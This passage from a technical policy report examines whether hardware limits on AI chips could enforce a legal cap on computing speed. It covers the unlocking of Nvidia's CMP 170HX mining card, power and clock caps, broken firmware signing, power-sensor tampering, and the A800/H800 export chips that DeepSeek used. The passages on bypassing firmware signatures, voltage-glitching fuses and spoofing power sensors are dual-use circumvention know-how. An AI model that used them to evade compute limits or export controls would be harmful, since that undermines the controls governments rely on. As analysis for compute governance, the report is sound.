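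The throttle's effectiveness depended on the work needed to rewrite software. niconiconi points out that many programs and libraries come precompiled and contain hand-tuned routines full of FMAs. Replacing an FMA with separate multiply and add instructions can also change results slightly, because the FMA rounds once and the separate instructions round twice. niconiconi modified an open-source compiler system to remove FMAs from existing programs automatically, but the patch did not cover every variant of the instruction. Xing considered PyTorch too large to modify easily.

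These obstacles matter most to individual owners. An AI company with thousands of throttled chips could rewrite its main routines once and use them on every chip, and anyone who published such routines would spare other owners the work. Nvidia also had an unusually easy choice of which instructions to slow, because miners did not need them. A government that wanted to slow AI would have to limit instructions that the chip's legitimate customers use all the time.

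### Language models on the restricted card

Xing tested the 8 GB card by running Qwen2.5-1.5B in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. The model has only 1.5 billion weights, so it fits in the card's memory. Xing ran it in six number formats, from 32-bit down to about 2-bit, and compared the results with an A100's. To make the comparison, Xing scaled down the A100's results to account for the card's fewer cores in prefill and its slightly lower bandwidth in decode.

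Even without FMA, prefill reached only 14 to 45 percent of the scaled A100 speed, probably because the program could not make good use of the tensor cores. Decode reached 39 to 78 percent with the original software. Removing FMA raised the lower end, and the compressed versions of the model (those with weights of about 8 bits or fewer) then decoded at 50 to 78 percent.

Removing FMA more than doubled prefill speed for the most compressed version but did not change it for the 16-bit and 32-bit versions. Xing suggests that llama.cpp relies heavily on 32-bit arithmetic when it works with compressed weights.

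The slowdown in decode fits the roofline model. Decode for one user with 4-bit weights takes about 4 operations per byte, which is far above the card's threshold of 0.3 with FMA and just below its threshold of 4.6 without it. A harsh enough arithmetic throttle can therefore slow even a single stream of tokens, but here avoiding FMA instructions undid much of the effect.

The card's small memory was probably a bigger obstacle to AI work than its slowed arithmetic. A model with 72 billion weights needs about 36 GB in 4-bit form, so holding it would have taken at least five of these cards.

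### The limits come off in 2026

In 2023 niconiconi expected that nobody would be able to modify the card's firmware for the foreseeable future, because the card accepted only firmware signed by Nvidia. That protection failed less than three years later, and KOCPC's *Best-value modded AI card appears!* (2026) traces the breakthrough to a June 2026 paper by Jon Pry of Arizona State University. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reports that by August, owners could download a free program that raised the usable memory from 8 GB to 64 GB, or from 10 GB to 40 GB on the other version.

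Krohn describes a software unlock that restored full arithmetic speed and 64 GB of memory. It exploited a flaw in Nvidia's firmware, so the attackers did not need the company's signing key. Krohn's group had loaded the mining card's firmware onto a test version of the A100 and concluded that the firmware, not fuses or defects in the chip, imposed the limits on arithmetic and memory. The unlock needs no soldering, and the owner can reverse it. An owner with an ordinary Linux computer can reuse it on one card after another.

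A thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, reproduces July 2026 tests of eight unlocked cards. The speed of 32-bit arithmetic rose from 0.39 to 12.6 trillion FLOP/s, and 16-bit matrix multiplication reached 163 trillion. A single card ran a 72-billion-weight model at 27 tokens per second. Eight cards together ran GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-weight model, at 30 tokens per second.

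The unlock left two restrictions in place, and the testers worked around both. Arithmetic on 8-bit integers was still slow, so they stored weights in 4 bits and did the arithmetic in 16 bits. The connections between cards were still limited to about 1 GB/s, so they gave each card its own consecutive layers of the model so that little data had to pass between cards. The slow connections made it impractical to split each layer across cards. When two cards shared every layer of the 72-billion-weight model, prefill of a 4,000-token prompt ran at 420 tokens per second, compared with 1,084 when each card had its own layers.

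*Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes how a hardware researcher went further in November 2026, disturbing the chip's power supply to burn additional fuses. This unlocked up to 80 GB of memory, most of the disabled cores and the direct link between GPUs. The attack worked because some burns relaxed the chip's restrictions. A secure design would make every burn tighten them, since burns are permanent.

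This attack requires physical access to each card and some skill with electronics, and the change is permanent. But the equipment costs only $8, according to Leong (2026) in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*. Ernicke, in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, reports that nine of the ten cards examined yielded the full 80 GB. Popular AI (2026), in *NVIDIA CMP 170HX*, reports that other owners have reproduced the result. Kate informed Nvidia before publishing the attack, and decided to publish after another researcher had independently found the same weakness.

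One of Kate's cards ran 18 percent faster than a retail A100 in a test of 16-bit arithmetic, because it had 124 working groups of cores and Nvidia enables only 108 on the A100. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the claim to beat an A100 rests on this one benchmark. Even a card that only matched an A100 would be a bargain. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* puts an A100 at $20,000 and the mining card at $2,500, ten times the $250 that Tom's Hardware quoted in August.

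The firmware limits lasted almost five years, much longer than any version of the mining limiter. This is only weak evidence that they were harder to break, because mining programs did not need the slowed instructions, and for years after Ethereum mining ended there was little demand for an old card with 8 GB of memory. Tom's Hardware links the new interest in the card to a memory shortage and high graphics card prices. A limit on a current AI chip would attract skilled attackers from the day the chip went on sale.

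The number of unlockable cards is small by the standards of AI companies. Xing estimates that Nvidia sold between 12,000 and 37,000 of them in its 2022 financial year, based on the company's mining revenue and guesses about how that revenue divided among models. At the speed measured on the forum, all of them together would provide 2 to 6 percent of the 10^20 FLOP/s cap that Aguirre proposes for a single AI system. A similar flaw in a chip that had sold in the millions would matter far more.

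### Reduced arithmetic on consumer cards

Chip makers have long reduced arithmetic speeds to separate product lines. According to niconiconi, they often restrict 64-bit (double-precision) arithmetic on consumer cards to keep those cards out of scientific computing. Many simulations need double precision, which games rarely use.

Replacement firmware has reversed at least one such reduction. During the mining boom, Chinese board makers built mining cards with the circuit board of AMD's Instinct MI50, a data-centre accelerator, and the configuration of the Radeon VII. The Radeon VII is a gaming card that uses essentially the same chip. niconiconi found sellers offering these mining cards for about $100 with firmware from a workstation model already installed, which restored 64-bit arithmetic to 5.5 trillion FLOP/s, the same as a real MI50.

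Nvidia's gaming cards have a limit that affects AI more directly. Their tensor cores run at half speed when they multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32-bit form, as most training does. Workstation cards with the same chips run these instructions at full speed. TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026) describes free software from October 2026 that removes the limit. On an RTX 3090 Ti, it raised the speed for one common 16-bit format from 87.5 to 157.4 trillion FLOP/s. On an RTX 4090, an independent owner measured smaller gains of 12 to 34 percent.

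Software on the owner's computer could change the registers that held the speed setting, so the owner did not have to alter the firmware or Nvidia's driver. The unlock made prefill 14 to 36 percent faster on the gaming cards but barely changed decode speed, so Nvidia's half-speed setting had done little to slow chatbots' answers.

All these unlocks restored circuits that were already on the chip. If a maker builds a chip with fewer arithmetic units, no change to firmware, registers or fuses can add more. That makes the limit much harder to remove, but the maker has to design a separate chip and cannot raise the limit later.

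## Clock and power limits on graphics cards

A GPU's limits on clock speed and power apply to every program it runs, whereas the limits on the CMP 170HX slowed particular instructions. Clock and power limits are an obvious candidate for enforcing a legal limit on computing speed because modern cards already have them, though enthusiasts have long tried to raise them.

### How a card holds itself to a limit

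A clock signal sets the pace of a chip's circuits. On Nvidia's GPUs, the core clock drives the arithmetic units and caches, and a separate clock drives the memory. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that, by default, the card runs at the highest clock speed its power and temperature allow.

A faster clock needs a higher voltage, so the card follows a voltage-frequency curve, a table of the voltage it needs at each speed. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, give the standard approximation for the resulting power:

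P ≈ P₀ + C × V² × f

Here P₀ is the power the chip uses regardless of its clock frequency f, C depends on the chip and the program, and V is the voltage. Because voltage rises roughly in step with frequency, *GreenLLM* (2025) treats power as proportional to the cube of the frequency. By that rule, halving a chip's power lowers its clock frequency by only about 21 percent.

To enforce a power limit, a graphics card must measure the power it draws. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several cards apart and found that most models since 2012 pass the incoming current through resistors of known value. A monitoring chip measures the voltage across each resistor, which gives the current and therefore the power. If the power exceeds the limit, a controller lowers the clock and voltage. A cruder emergency mechanism in the hardware cuts the core clock to half or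 less if the chip gets too hot or the power supply signals a problem, according to the manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's tool for managing GPUs.

### Which settings bind the owner

Anyone with administrator rights on the host computer can use nvidia-smi to set a power limit or lock the core or memory clock to a chosen speed, and can undo these settings with another command. The settings are for the convenience of the owner, who may want to save electricity or keep a machine cool. They restrict only people without those rights, such as the users of a shared supercomputer.

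The administrator can set a power limit only within the range the card reports. One user on the NVIDIA Developer Forums tried to set 80 watts (W) and got an error because that card accepted only 100 to 250 W. The top of the range, the voltage-frequency curve, the top clock speed and the emergency slowdown all constrain the owner. On Nvidia's Rubin chips, an administrator can also shift the voltage-frequency curve, but only in the direction that slows the chip.

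A legal speed limit would therefore have to lower the maximum the card accepts. On gaming cards, that maximum is stored in the video BIOS, the card's firmware, which also sets its clock speeds, voltages and fan behaviour.

### Enthusiasts and signed card firmware

For years, owners could raise these limits by editing the video BIOS with free programs such as NiBiTor and writing it back to the card. Nvidia ended this with the GeForce 900 series, launched in 2014. On these cards, the Falcon security processor will not start the GPU with firmware that Nvidia has not signed.

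The check stopped most enthusiasts from installing edited firmware for about nine years. In August 2023, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* reported that two hobbyists had independently released tools that bypassed it. Owners of cards up to the RTX 20 series (2018) could once again install edited firmware with higher power limits. The tools were free to download and required no work on the circuit board, so the attack could be reused across several generations of cards.

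The RTX 30 and 40 series still rejected edited firmware. But the tools also disabled a separate check that tied firmware to a particular manufacturer's card, so owners could install firmware that Nvidia had signed for a different model. For example, newer RTX 4090 cards ran at up to 1.07 volts, and installing firmware from older ones raised the maximum to 1.1 volts. Owners of Nvidia's own version of a card could switch to another brand's firmware with a higher power limit.

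This second method would be a serious problem for an export limit. If a maker sold the same chip with a cap abroad and without one at home, the uncapped firmware would carry a valid signature. The capped chip would need another way to reject it, such as a fuse that identifies the chip as the capped version.

### The Nouveau driver

Signed firmware also kept many Nvidia cards slow on Linux for years, though Nvidia did not present this as a speed limit. Nouveau is an open-source driver that volunteers and a few paid developers built by reverse engineering Nvidia's cards. A card starts at a low clock speed, and the driver has to raise it in a step developers call reclocking. Herbst (2016) reports in *Nouveau* that the driver could by then change the core clock on most cards up to Nvidia's Maxwell generation.

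In September 2014, Nvidia's Andy Ritger warned the project that some functions of new chips would work only with firmware signed by the company. In his message, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* (Ritger, 2014), he wrote that he expected the list of restricted functions to grow and suspected that this would "not be the most popular decision". The change came with the second wave of Maxwell chips, used in most of the GeForce 900 series.

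Nouveau's developers then had to wait for Nvidia to supply firmware. The first release, in February 2016, enabled graphics but left the power-management processor, which also needed signed firmware, unusable (Courbot, 2016, *GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*). The next generation, Pascal, had the same problem. Its new firmware would let games run but would not enable reclocking, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source*. XDC's *Nouveau* (2017), a status report at a conference for graphics developers, still listed the power-management firmware as missing.

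The restriction damaged the whole Nouveau project. In the talk *nouveau*, Airlie, an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, said that slow clocks made further work on the driver hard to justify. By then, Nouveau had only one full-time developer.

Nvidia provided the way around the lock, which nobody on the Nouveau project had broken. It had added a new processor to its chips from 2018 onwards and moved much of its own driver's work into signed firmware for that processor. In November 2023, Linux developers accepted code that let Nouveau use this firmware on the RTX 20 series and newer cards, according to Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7*. RTX 20 and 30 cards need the firmware to reach higher clocks under Nouveau, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

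In the Phoronix Forums thread *Red Hat Experimenting With "NVK" Nouveau Open-Source Vulkan Driver*, a Nouveau developer confirmed that older Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards would remain without proper clock control. In *drm/nouveau*, Kling (2025) proposed reclocking for one Pascal chip, but that chip is part of a larger processor with a separate controller for the GPU's clock.

The firmware speed limit on Nouveau has lasted the longest of the cases so far. More than nine years passed between Ritger's warning and the Linux 6.7 code, and the limit was never lifted on many cards. One reason is that the cards ran slowly by default. Removing a cap only requires disabling something, but Nouveau's developers needed working power-management firmware that the chip would accept, and only Nvidia could sign it. Owners of chips that need a licence to run at full speed would be in a similar position.

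The limit also faced unusually weak opposition. Anyone who wanted full speed could install Nvidia's own driver, so only people who insisted on open-source software had a reason to attack the signature check. A bypass may still have been possible. A participant in the same forum discussion wrote that people who modify Nintendo Switch consoles, which use an Nvidia chip, had worked extensively on bypassing the signing system, but that Nouveau's maintainers refused to accept their contributions. An AI company trying to escape a government's speed limit might have no official way to get full speed, and it might be more willing than Nouveau's maintainers to use a bypass.

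### When the power sensor is wrong

A power cap limits the power that the sensor reports, which may differ from the power the chip uses:

true ceiling = cap × (true power ÷ reported power)

If a sensor reports half the true power, a card with a 300 W cap can draw 600 W. Yang and colleagues note that extreme overclockers have exploited this by tampering with the sensing circuits of individual cards.

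The owner's gain in speed depends on how tight the cap is. By the cube rule, doubling the power raises the clock by about 26 percent, but the gain can be much larger under a very low cap. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) measured an H100 running Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, under different power limits. The card produced 781 tokens per second at 200 W and 1,833 at 400 W. An H100 with a 200 W cap and a sensor that reported half the true power would therefore run the model about 2.3 times as fast as the cap was supposed to allow.

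Untampered sensors are also inaccurate. Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPUs and found an error of about 5 percent in the power that nvidia-smi reports, or around 30 W on a 700 W chip. On the A100 and H100, the readings covered only a quarter of the running time. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that Nvidia's GPUs update their readings only about ten times a second. The card's own controller may react much faster, but an inspector who relied on these readings could miss short bursts of work.

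Chips may also exceed very low power caps. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) set a 200 W limit on Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, but it drew about 250 W during memory-heavy work. *AI Application Benchmarking* found that AMD's MI300X did not reliably stay within limits set below 400 W. A clock limit would not depend on the power sensor.

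### Effects on prefill

Prefill is mostly limited by arithmetic, so it should slow down when the core clock falls. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports clock speeds on an H200 limited to 600 W instead of its usual 700 W. Matrix multiplications ran at 1.5 to 1.6 GHz during prefill, compared with about 1.83 GHz during decode, because prefill used enough power to reach the limit and decode did not.

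None of the power-cap experiments gives a full set of prefill speeds, but training is a reasonable substitute because large matrix multiplications dominate both. *AI Application Benchmarking* reports training speeds for Llama 3 8B at several power limits. At 400 W, the H100 kept 82 percent of its 700 W speed, almost exactly what the cube rule predicts. At 200 W, the rule predicts 66 percent, but the chip kept only 32 percent. The rule fails at low power because it ignores P₀, and the memory's power use also leaves less for the core. In tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, the H100's memory alone drew 100 to 110 W during matrix multiplication.

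Direct measurements of prefill under clock limits are less convincing. *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling* (2025) compared a GPU at 180 MHz and 2,842 MHz. On average, prefill took 7 to 26 percent longer at the lower clock, depending on the batch size, and decode time changed by less than 1 percent. A lower clock should slow prefill, but a sixteenfold cut should slow arithmetic-limited work far more than this. Perhaps fixed software delays took up most of the time, or the card did not stay at the set clock speed.

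### Effects on decode

Decode speed depends mainly on memory speed, and a power cap doesn't change the memory clock. Ujeniya and colleagues found that the memory clock stayed constant on both the H100 and the H200 at every power limit from 200 to 700 W. In a test that mostly moved data, the H100 kept its full memory bandwidth even at 200 W.

Ma and colleagues tested decode by running models with about 4 billion weights on an H200 under power caps from 280 to 700 W. Decode typically drew less than 300 W, which is below most of the caps, and throughput changed by less than 3 percent. With large batches and long answers, however, the chip drew much more power, and a 280 W cap cut throughput by up to 44 percent. Locking the core clock at 780 MHz, about 39 percent of its maximum, usually reduced throughput by around 1 percent or less.

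These results probably overstate how well decode withstands a cap. Ma and colleagues ran their software in a mode that left the GPU idle more than half the time in short tests, so a slower clock could fill some of that idle time instead of slowing decode. They acknowledge that more efficient software would increase power draw.

Two later experiments with larger models showed a sharp drop in speed below a certain power cap. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran a model with 27 billion weights on two RTX PRO 6000 server cards. The model produced about 48 tokens per second for a single user at any power cap from 400 to 600 W per card. At 300 W, it was 3.1 times slower.

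Kim and colleagues, who work for a company that develops power-control software, tested a model with 235 billion weights on Nvidia B200 chips, running prefill and decode on separate chips. Decode speed stayed flat down to about 430 W but was 36 percent lower at 350 W. In another test, locking the decode chips to a low core clock cut output by 31 to 33 percent, so a strict enough clock limit can slow decode.

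The drop occurs because the core issues the requests that keep the memory busy. When Ujeniya and colleagues put tight caps on the H200, its memory could draw up to about 220 W, and the controller slowed the core to as little as 345 MHz, which was too slow to use the full memory bandwidth.

| Chip and work | Limit | Speed kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, training (substitute for prefill) | 400 W | 82% | *AI Application Benchmarking* |
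| H100, training | 200 W | 32% | *AI Application Benchmarking* |
| H200, training | 400 W | 65% | *AI Application Benchmarking* |
| H200, training | 200 W | 26% | *AI Application Benchmarking* |
| H200, decode, short answers | 280 W | At least 97% | Ma and colleagues |
| H200, decode, large batch and long answers | 280 W | As little as 56% | Ma and colleagues |
| RTX PRO 6000, mostly decode, one user | 400 W | About 100% | Luo and colleagues |
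| RTX PRO 6000, mostly decode, one user | 300 W | 32% | Luo and colleagues |
| B200, decode | 430 W | About 100% | Kim and colleagues |
| B200, decode | 350 W | 64% | Kim and colleagues |

The percentages for each limit use a baseline of 700 W for the H100 and H200, the 600 W setting for the RTX PRO 6000, and uncapped speed for the B200.

### Setting a cap that slows AI output

A moderate power cap would slow training and prefill but might not slow a chatbot's answers. To slow decode as well, a regulator would have to set the cap below the point where speed drops sharply, and that point is hard to specify in a rule. Kim and colleagues found that it depends on the model, its number format and the software that runs it. They recommend repeating the measurement, which takes about an hour, whenever the software changes.

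Operators could also choose models that cope better with the limit. One design that Ma and colleagues tested replaces most attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with all of them. For answers of about 1,000 tokens, it lost less than 5 percent of its throughput at 390 MHz, even with 32 users at once. It also kept its speed under the 280 W cap that slowed other models by up to 44 percent.

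A cap on the memory clock would affect decode more directly. Nvidia already lets administrators set this clock, although on H100-generation chips a change takes effect only after the GPU restarts. As with the power limit, the setting would have to move into firmware that the owner cannot change.

Even a strict power cap on every chip could increase an operator's total output if the operator is short of electricity rather than chips. In *AI Application Benchmarking*, the H100 produced 67 percent as many tokens per second at 300 W as at 700 W. If each chip used its full allowance, a site with a fixed supply of power for its GPUs could run 2.3 times as many chips at the lower limit and produce about 57 percent more tokens. The operator would have to buy the extra chips, which the cap would not prevent.

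## The A800 and H800, export chips with slower links

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of fast AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that kept their full speed for AI arithmetic but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. New rules ended their sale in China a year later. Here the law set the limit, and Nvidia's legal right to sell the chips depended partly on whether an owner could remove it.

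### The thresholds of October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set two thresholds for chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to send China a chip that met both, and the Bureau would review most applications with a presumption of refusal.

One threshold was a transfer rate of 600 GB/s. This counted both directions of every connection to other chips, except connections to the chip's working memory. The other was an arithmetic score of 4,800:

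score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip reached a score of 4,800 if it could do 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If its score varied with the number format, the rule used the highest. Multiplying by the number of bits makes the score depend less on the format than Aguirre's cap in FLOP/s does. By Nvidia's figures, one Rubin chip would score 64,000 with 16-bit numbers and 200,000 with 4-bit numbers, a gap of about three times, compared with 12.5 times in FLOP/s.

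The A100 scored 4,992 and had 600 GB/s of direct links to other GPUs, so it met both thresholds. Nvidia could have avoided the licence requirement by cutting the chip's arithmetic speed by 4 percent. It slowed the links instead, a change that also avoided the requirement for the H100. Getting the H100 below 4,800 would have meant cutting that chip's arithmetic speed by about 70 percent.

### What "programmable" meant for reversible limits

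The transfer-rate threshold covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" 600 GB/s. A chip that left the factory at 400 GB/s would still need a licence if someone could reprogram it to reach 600. If Nvidia had put the limit in the driver, which the owner can replace, the rule would presumably have treated the A800 like the A100.

Neither the entry for these chips nor its technical notes defined "programmable" or specified who had to be able to program the chip. On a broad reading, a chip with its limit in signed firmware would still be programmable because the maker could change the limit, while a narrow reading would count only changes that a customer could make. It is also unclear how the rule would treat a chip if someone found a way to unlock it years after its sale. One technical note favoured exporters by defining the transfer rate as the highest value that the manufacturer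 claims in a manual or brochure.

The wording gave Nvidia a stronger reason to make the limit permanent than it had with the mining limiter. Nvidia was embarrassed when miners bypassed that limiter, but it faced no legal penalty. With the export chips, a company risked breaking the law if it shipped them without a licence and the limit could be reversed.

### How Nvidia cut the links

Nvidia disclosed in late August 2022 that the Commerce Department had restricted exports of the A100. In November, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronews (2022), it announced the A800, which it said had gone into production in the third quarter and "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. In AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, a spokesperson attributed the A800's compliance to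 its hardware.

The A800 was almost certainly an A100 with some of its NVLinks, Nvidia's direct connections between GPUs, disabled. Nvidia could hardly have designed new silicon in the few weeks between the August restriction and the end of the third quarter. FiberMall, a supplier of network equipment, shows a readout from a machine with eight A800s in which each chip has 8 NVLinks, compared with 12 on the A100. Each link still runs at 50 GB/s, so the total fell from 600 to 400 GB/s, which matches Nvidia's datasheet for the 40 GB version of the A800.

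On the H800, Nvidia cut the total NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H100 has 18 links of 50 GB/s each, so the H800 presumably has 8. *NVIDIA Fabric Manager* (2019), a guide to the software that manages these links, supports this. It tells administrators to set up A800 and H800 servers like A100 and H100 servers, and the only difference it mentions is the number of NVLinks. Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI.

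HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility that Nvidia had stopped well short of 600 GB/s to leave room for a faster model later. The gap was smaller than it looked because the rule also counted the connection to the host computer, which adds about 64 GB/s on the A800 and 128 GB/s on the H800, for totals of roughly 464 and 528 GB/s.

Nvidia does not seem to have published how it disabled the links. HotHardware guessed that it used a lock like the one on its gaming cards, but fuses would fit the company's statements better. The CMP 170HX, a mining card built on the same chip, is some evidence for fuses, because the firmware unlock left its NVLinks disabled and only burning additional fuses restored them. If the A800 uses the same mechanism, its limit would be hard to remove with software, but a skilled owner prepared to work on each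 chip separately might be able to do it.

There seems to be no English-language report of anyone restoring the missing links on an A800 or H800. A Chinese-language report may exist, since Nvidia made the chips for customers in China. Even if there were no reports in any language, that would be weak evidence that the limit is hard to remove. A company that unlocked its chips would have little reason to announce it, and hobbyists gain nothing from faster links unless they own several of these expensive GPUs.

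The Chinese AI company DeepSeek provides slightly better evidence. Its engineers had reason to want faster links and were skilled enough to program the H800 at a very low level, but their papers treat the link speed as fixed and describe ways to work around it.

### Training DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the hardware shaped the design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. A typical layer contains 256 small sub-networks called experts, from which the model chooses 8 for each token, and one more expert that every token uses. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The experts sit on different GPUs, so the GPUs constantly send tokens to each other.

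DeepSeek's servers hold eight GPUs each. Within a server, NVLink carries 200 GB/s in each direction, or about 160 GB/s in practice. Each GPU also has a network card that connects it to other servers at 50 GB/s over InfiniBand, a fast networking standard. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight cards per server as compensation for the reduced NVLink speed, although Nvidia's own H100 servers also have eight.

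The clearest effect of the cut was that DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism. This technique splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs, which must combine their partial results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues call it inefficient over the reduced NVLink. To do without it, DeepSeek had to save memory on each chip, for example by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them. It divided the model into 16 groups of layers and spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs.

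DeepSeek's other main adaptations dealt with InfiniBand, which is slower than even the reduced NVLink:

- **Overlapping work.** Communication between servers took about as long as the computation. If the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent half their time waiting. A scheduling method called DualPipe let them do both at once and hid most of the delay.
- **Limiting destinations.** DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right GPUs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates that this arrangement could have handled up to 13 chosen experts per token at the same communication cost. V3 uses 8, so NVLink had capacity to spare for this traffic.

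Communication occupied 20 of each chip's 132 groups of cores. If faster links had freed all 20, each chip would have had 18 percent more cores for computation. That is a rough upper limit on how much computing capacity DeepSeek lost to the NVLink cut with this arrangement of the model. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because a cluster of H100s would also need cores to manage InfiniBand traffic. An arrangement that used tensor parallelism might have gained more from full-speed links, but DeepSeek does not seem to have published a comparison.

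The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and leaving out earlier research and test runs. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training took 250 billion operations per token. The main training stage processed 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours, so by that estimate each H800 averaged about 390 trillion FLOP/s. That is almost two-fifths of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers, though V3 did most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, for which the rating is twice as high.

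The number of chips may have been a bigger constraint than the speed of their links. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

### How link speed limits inference

A cap on link speed might be expected to slow training more than decode. Mixture-of-experts models can be an exception when operators spread them over many chips, because every layer has to send each token to its experts and collect the results before the next layer can start. Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect for an idealised system in which each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time:

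time per exchange = (1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 values ÷ link speed

Each value takes one byte on the way to an expert and two on the way back. At InfiniBand's 50 GB/s, an exchange takes 121 microseconds. The system alternates between two batches, so each layer needs two exchanges, and the exchanges for V3's 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds in total. Each user would receive at most about 67 tokens per second, however fast the chips compute. The links in Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 system run at 900 GB/s in each direction, which would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. Both limits are theoretical, and Zhao and colleagues have not tested the higher one.

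Unlike most limits on arithmetic speed, a link limit could therefore slow a single fast stream of output. But operators can partly compensate with software. V3 can predict an extra token at each step and check it at the next. This prediction is right 80 to 90 percent of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. An operator could also choose a model that fits on fewer chips.

The October 2022 rule allowed links much faster than the InfiniBand cards in this calculation. At the H800's NVLink speed of 200 GB/s in each direction, the same formula gives about 270 tokens per second. DeepSeek could not reach that with its H800 servers because NVLink connected only eight GPUs, too few to give each expert its own chip. The speed of this kind of model depends on both the speed of each link and the number of chips the fast links connect.

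### The October 2023 rule

A year later the Bureau replaced the thresholds. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new entry for advanced chips dropped the transfer-rate test, so slowing the links no longer exempted a fast chip. The Bureau wrote in reply to a public comment that it had kept this test, but the new entry does not contain one. A 150 GB/s threshold does remain in a separate entry for less powerful chips, which has much lighter restrictions.

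The Bureau also replaced the arithmetic score with a more precisely defined one called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bits per number

The formula includes a factor of 2 because chipmakers count a multiply-add as two operations. The reseller Viperatech lists the A800 at the same 16-bit speed as the A100, 312 trillion FLOP/s, or 156 trillion multiply-adds per second. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, above the new threshold of 4,800. The H800's TPP is about 16,000.

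With a TPP threshold alone, a maker could sell several smaller chips, each below 4,800, for buyers to combine. To prevent this, the Bureau added a measure of how much performance a maker fits into each square millimetre of silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in mm²

The area includes every logic die (a piece of silicon that holds processing circuits) made with modern, non-planar transistors. The table shows how the thresholds apply to four imaginary data-centre chips.

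| TPP | Die area | Performance density | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 600 mm² | 8.0 | Licence required, because TPP is at least 4,800 |
| 2,400 | 300 mm² | 8.0 | Licence required, because TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 |
| 2,400 | 600 mm² | 4.0 | Exporter may notify the Bureau instead of applying for a licence |
| 2,300 | 800 mm² | 2.9 | Outside the entry |

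The second chip is half of the first. It would have escaped a limit based on TPP alone, but its density is unchanged, so it still needs a licence. For chips like the third, the Bureau had 25 days to review a notification and could refuse it.

The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023. But Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the government had applied it immediately to shipments of the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. Server maker Lenovo withdrew the H800 from its range, according to Lenovo Press. The government could stop further sales, but chips already in China kept working at the same speed, and DeepSeek released V3 more than a year later. A renewable licence built into the chips might have let the government slow them after delivery.

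The new entry also dropped the phrase "programmable to have". It bases TPP on the highest speed theoretically possible, which is assumed to be the highest speed the manufacturer claims. This leaves some doubt about which speed counts for a chip slowed by reversible firmware, because its circuits could run faster than the manufacturer claims.

The density formula also gives makers a reason to slow down large chips. Disabled circuits still count towards the die area, so turning off part of a chip lowers both its TPP and its density. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needed no licence under the entry if its die was larger than about 750 mm². Nvidia's next export chip, the H20, met both conditions.

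## The H20, a chip slow at arithmetic and fast at inference

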